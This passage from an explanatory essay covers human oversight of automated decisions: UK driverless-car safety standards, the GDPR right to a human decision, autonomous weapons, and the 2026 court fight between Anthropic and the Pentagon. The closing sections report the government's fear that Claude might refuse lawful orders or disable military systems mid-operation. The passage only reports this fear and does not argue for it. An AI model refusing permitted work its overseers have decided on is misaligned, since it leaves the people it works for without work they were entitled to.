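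One model for the public vote is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve surveillance technology after a department publishes a report on it. Such a vote makes leaders answer for their choice, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a small group that suffers most of the errors, because a majority could approve a system that works well for everyone else. Green also offers no evidence that these votes lead to fewer wrong decisions, so his proposal is as untested as the human oversight he criticizes.

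### The careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a car can drive itself on British roads without a person watching it only if the transport secretary decides that it can do so safely and legally. The government's safety principles for this decision must aim to ensure that authorized cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with these cars than without them.

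*Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a government research report, describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human drivers too. It is a higher standard than Waymo's benchmark, the average driver. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered two other standards: safer than the average driver, and as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault.

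Whether a driverless car is allowed on the road can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose that, over the same distance, all human drivers have 100 injury crashes, careful and competent drivers have 60, and a new driverless car has 75. The car would be safer than the average driver but fail the British standard. Keeping it off the road would mean 25 more crashes if it would have replaced average drivers, but 15 fewer if it would have replaced careful and competent ones.

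In *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the draft principles, the Department for Transport rejected any standard above "careful and competent", arguing that nobody had defined one and that a higher standard could delay the safety benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because British trials are too small to provide enough data, collision records are incomplete in some areas, and the results would come too late for a decision made before deployment. Even Waymo's 271 million miles were too few to settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths, which supports the department's point about the amount of data.

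The ten draft principles instead describe behavior, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. Government examiners have adapted the framework for human driving tests to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. It would judge them against a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

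A behavioral test can include rare situations that a car might not meet in a year of trials, but it covers only the situations examiners think of. Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes than average drivers but still drove past stopped school buses. The department expects careful behavior by each car to make the roads safer overall, and it will have to check this in annual reports after the cars are in use.

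Measuring the human standard will also be difficult. Under the draft, any comparison with people should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The draft addresses the problem that averages can hide harm to particular groups by stating that cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. It leaves out explainability, which the department thinks other rules should cover.

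The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final principles should go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), a trade body for insurance brokers. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened in May, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the first service, Wayve's cars on the Uber app, did not use it. Those cars have a private hire licence, which requires a human driver. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports that another company, Freenow by Lyft, hopes to start fully driverless trips as early as 2027.

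### Decisions that may be owed a human judge

Proof of performance would not satisfy people who think some decisions require a human, however accurate the machine is. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity and says the provision protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

An algorithm treats people according to features that its designers or its training data made relevant. A defendant may have missed court for a reason that nobody anticipated, such as caring for a dying parent. The argument is that to do him justice, someone has to understand that reason, decide how much it should matter and answer for the result. Green cites the researcher Reuben Binns for the view that individual justice needs human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. On this view, leaving a defendant's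 case entirely to a machine wrongs him even if the machine reaches the right answer.

The strongest reply is that a right to a human judge can harm the people it is meant to respect. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges needlessly detained about 200 more people per 10,000 defendants than the algorithm would have at the same release rate. It is hard to see how this respected their dignity. A right to an accurate decision, honest reasons for it and a real chance to contest it might be better. Green also cites the law professor Aziz Huq, who opposes a general right to a human decision.

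This reply works best when there is a fact to predict, such as whether a defendant will return to court. It is weaker for a decision about mercy, because no later event shows how much mercy someone deserved, so there is no error rate to compare. Letting each defendant choose between a judge and an algorithm would avoid forcing either on anyone. But a defendant could choose the judge because he knows she is lenient, and the public also has an interest in whether he returns for trial.

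### Machines that decide to kill

The objection is strongest when the decision is whether to kill. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. They also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Some people, of whom the roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best known, believe that machines could follow these laws better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect its own life, so it can wait to shoot until it is clear that a person is armed. It doesn't get angry, as a soldier might after a friend's death, and it can record everything it does. Advocates of this view say robots should be compared with how frightened and exhausted soldiers actually behave.

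The practical objection is that nobody has shown that such a machine exists, and doing so would be difficult. Investigators may never identify the people killed in a strike, so even the basic error rate would be uncertain. Enemies would also learn how the machine identifies targets and disguise themselves accordingly. A single fault could cause a whole fleet to repeat the same unlawful attack before anyone noticed.

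Other objections would remain even if the machine were accurate. Nobody can measure how many civilian deaths a destroyed bridge is worth, so somebody has to make that judgment. A court can't punish a machine, and a commander may not have foreseen what it would do, so the blame could fall on nobody, or on a junior operator in the "moral crumple zone", who is blamed despite having had little control over the machine. Some critics also hold that nobody should die because of a calculation unless another person has considered whether to spare them.

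Santoro answers that commanders can make the difficult judgments beforehand, when they set the system's limits. This is convincing for a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, because the target is distinctive and people have only seconds to respond. It is much less convincing in a town, where a commander can't foresee who will be standing next to the target. In both settings, a shot can't be reversed, whether the system or a soldier fires it.

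### Current US policy

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive, according to the Associated Press article *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

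Military planners already expect human involvement to decrease. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. The revision anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, and says that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement and the doctrine could both be true, since the statement is about current practice.

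Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for a new military command devoted to autonomous warfare. Yet people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over who sets limits on military AI reached the courts in 2026. While negotiating a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use them for anything the Pentagon considered lawful. When Anthropic refused, he designated the company a supply-chain risk, which blocked it from certain military contracts. Anthropic sued in March.

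The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers AI models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon says that private companies should not constrain military action. The Justice Department added that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation. Anthropic fears an attack on the wrong people, and the government fears a system that refuses a lawful order when lives depend on it. A restriction that prevents some wrongful attacks could also cause such refusals.

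The courts have split because the Pentagon used two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation under one of them "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California judge required evidence of a bad motive, while the majority in Washington held that a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to work was enough under the second law. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under the second law too.

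Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough to kill without human approval. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.
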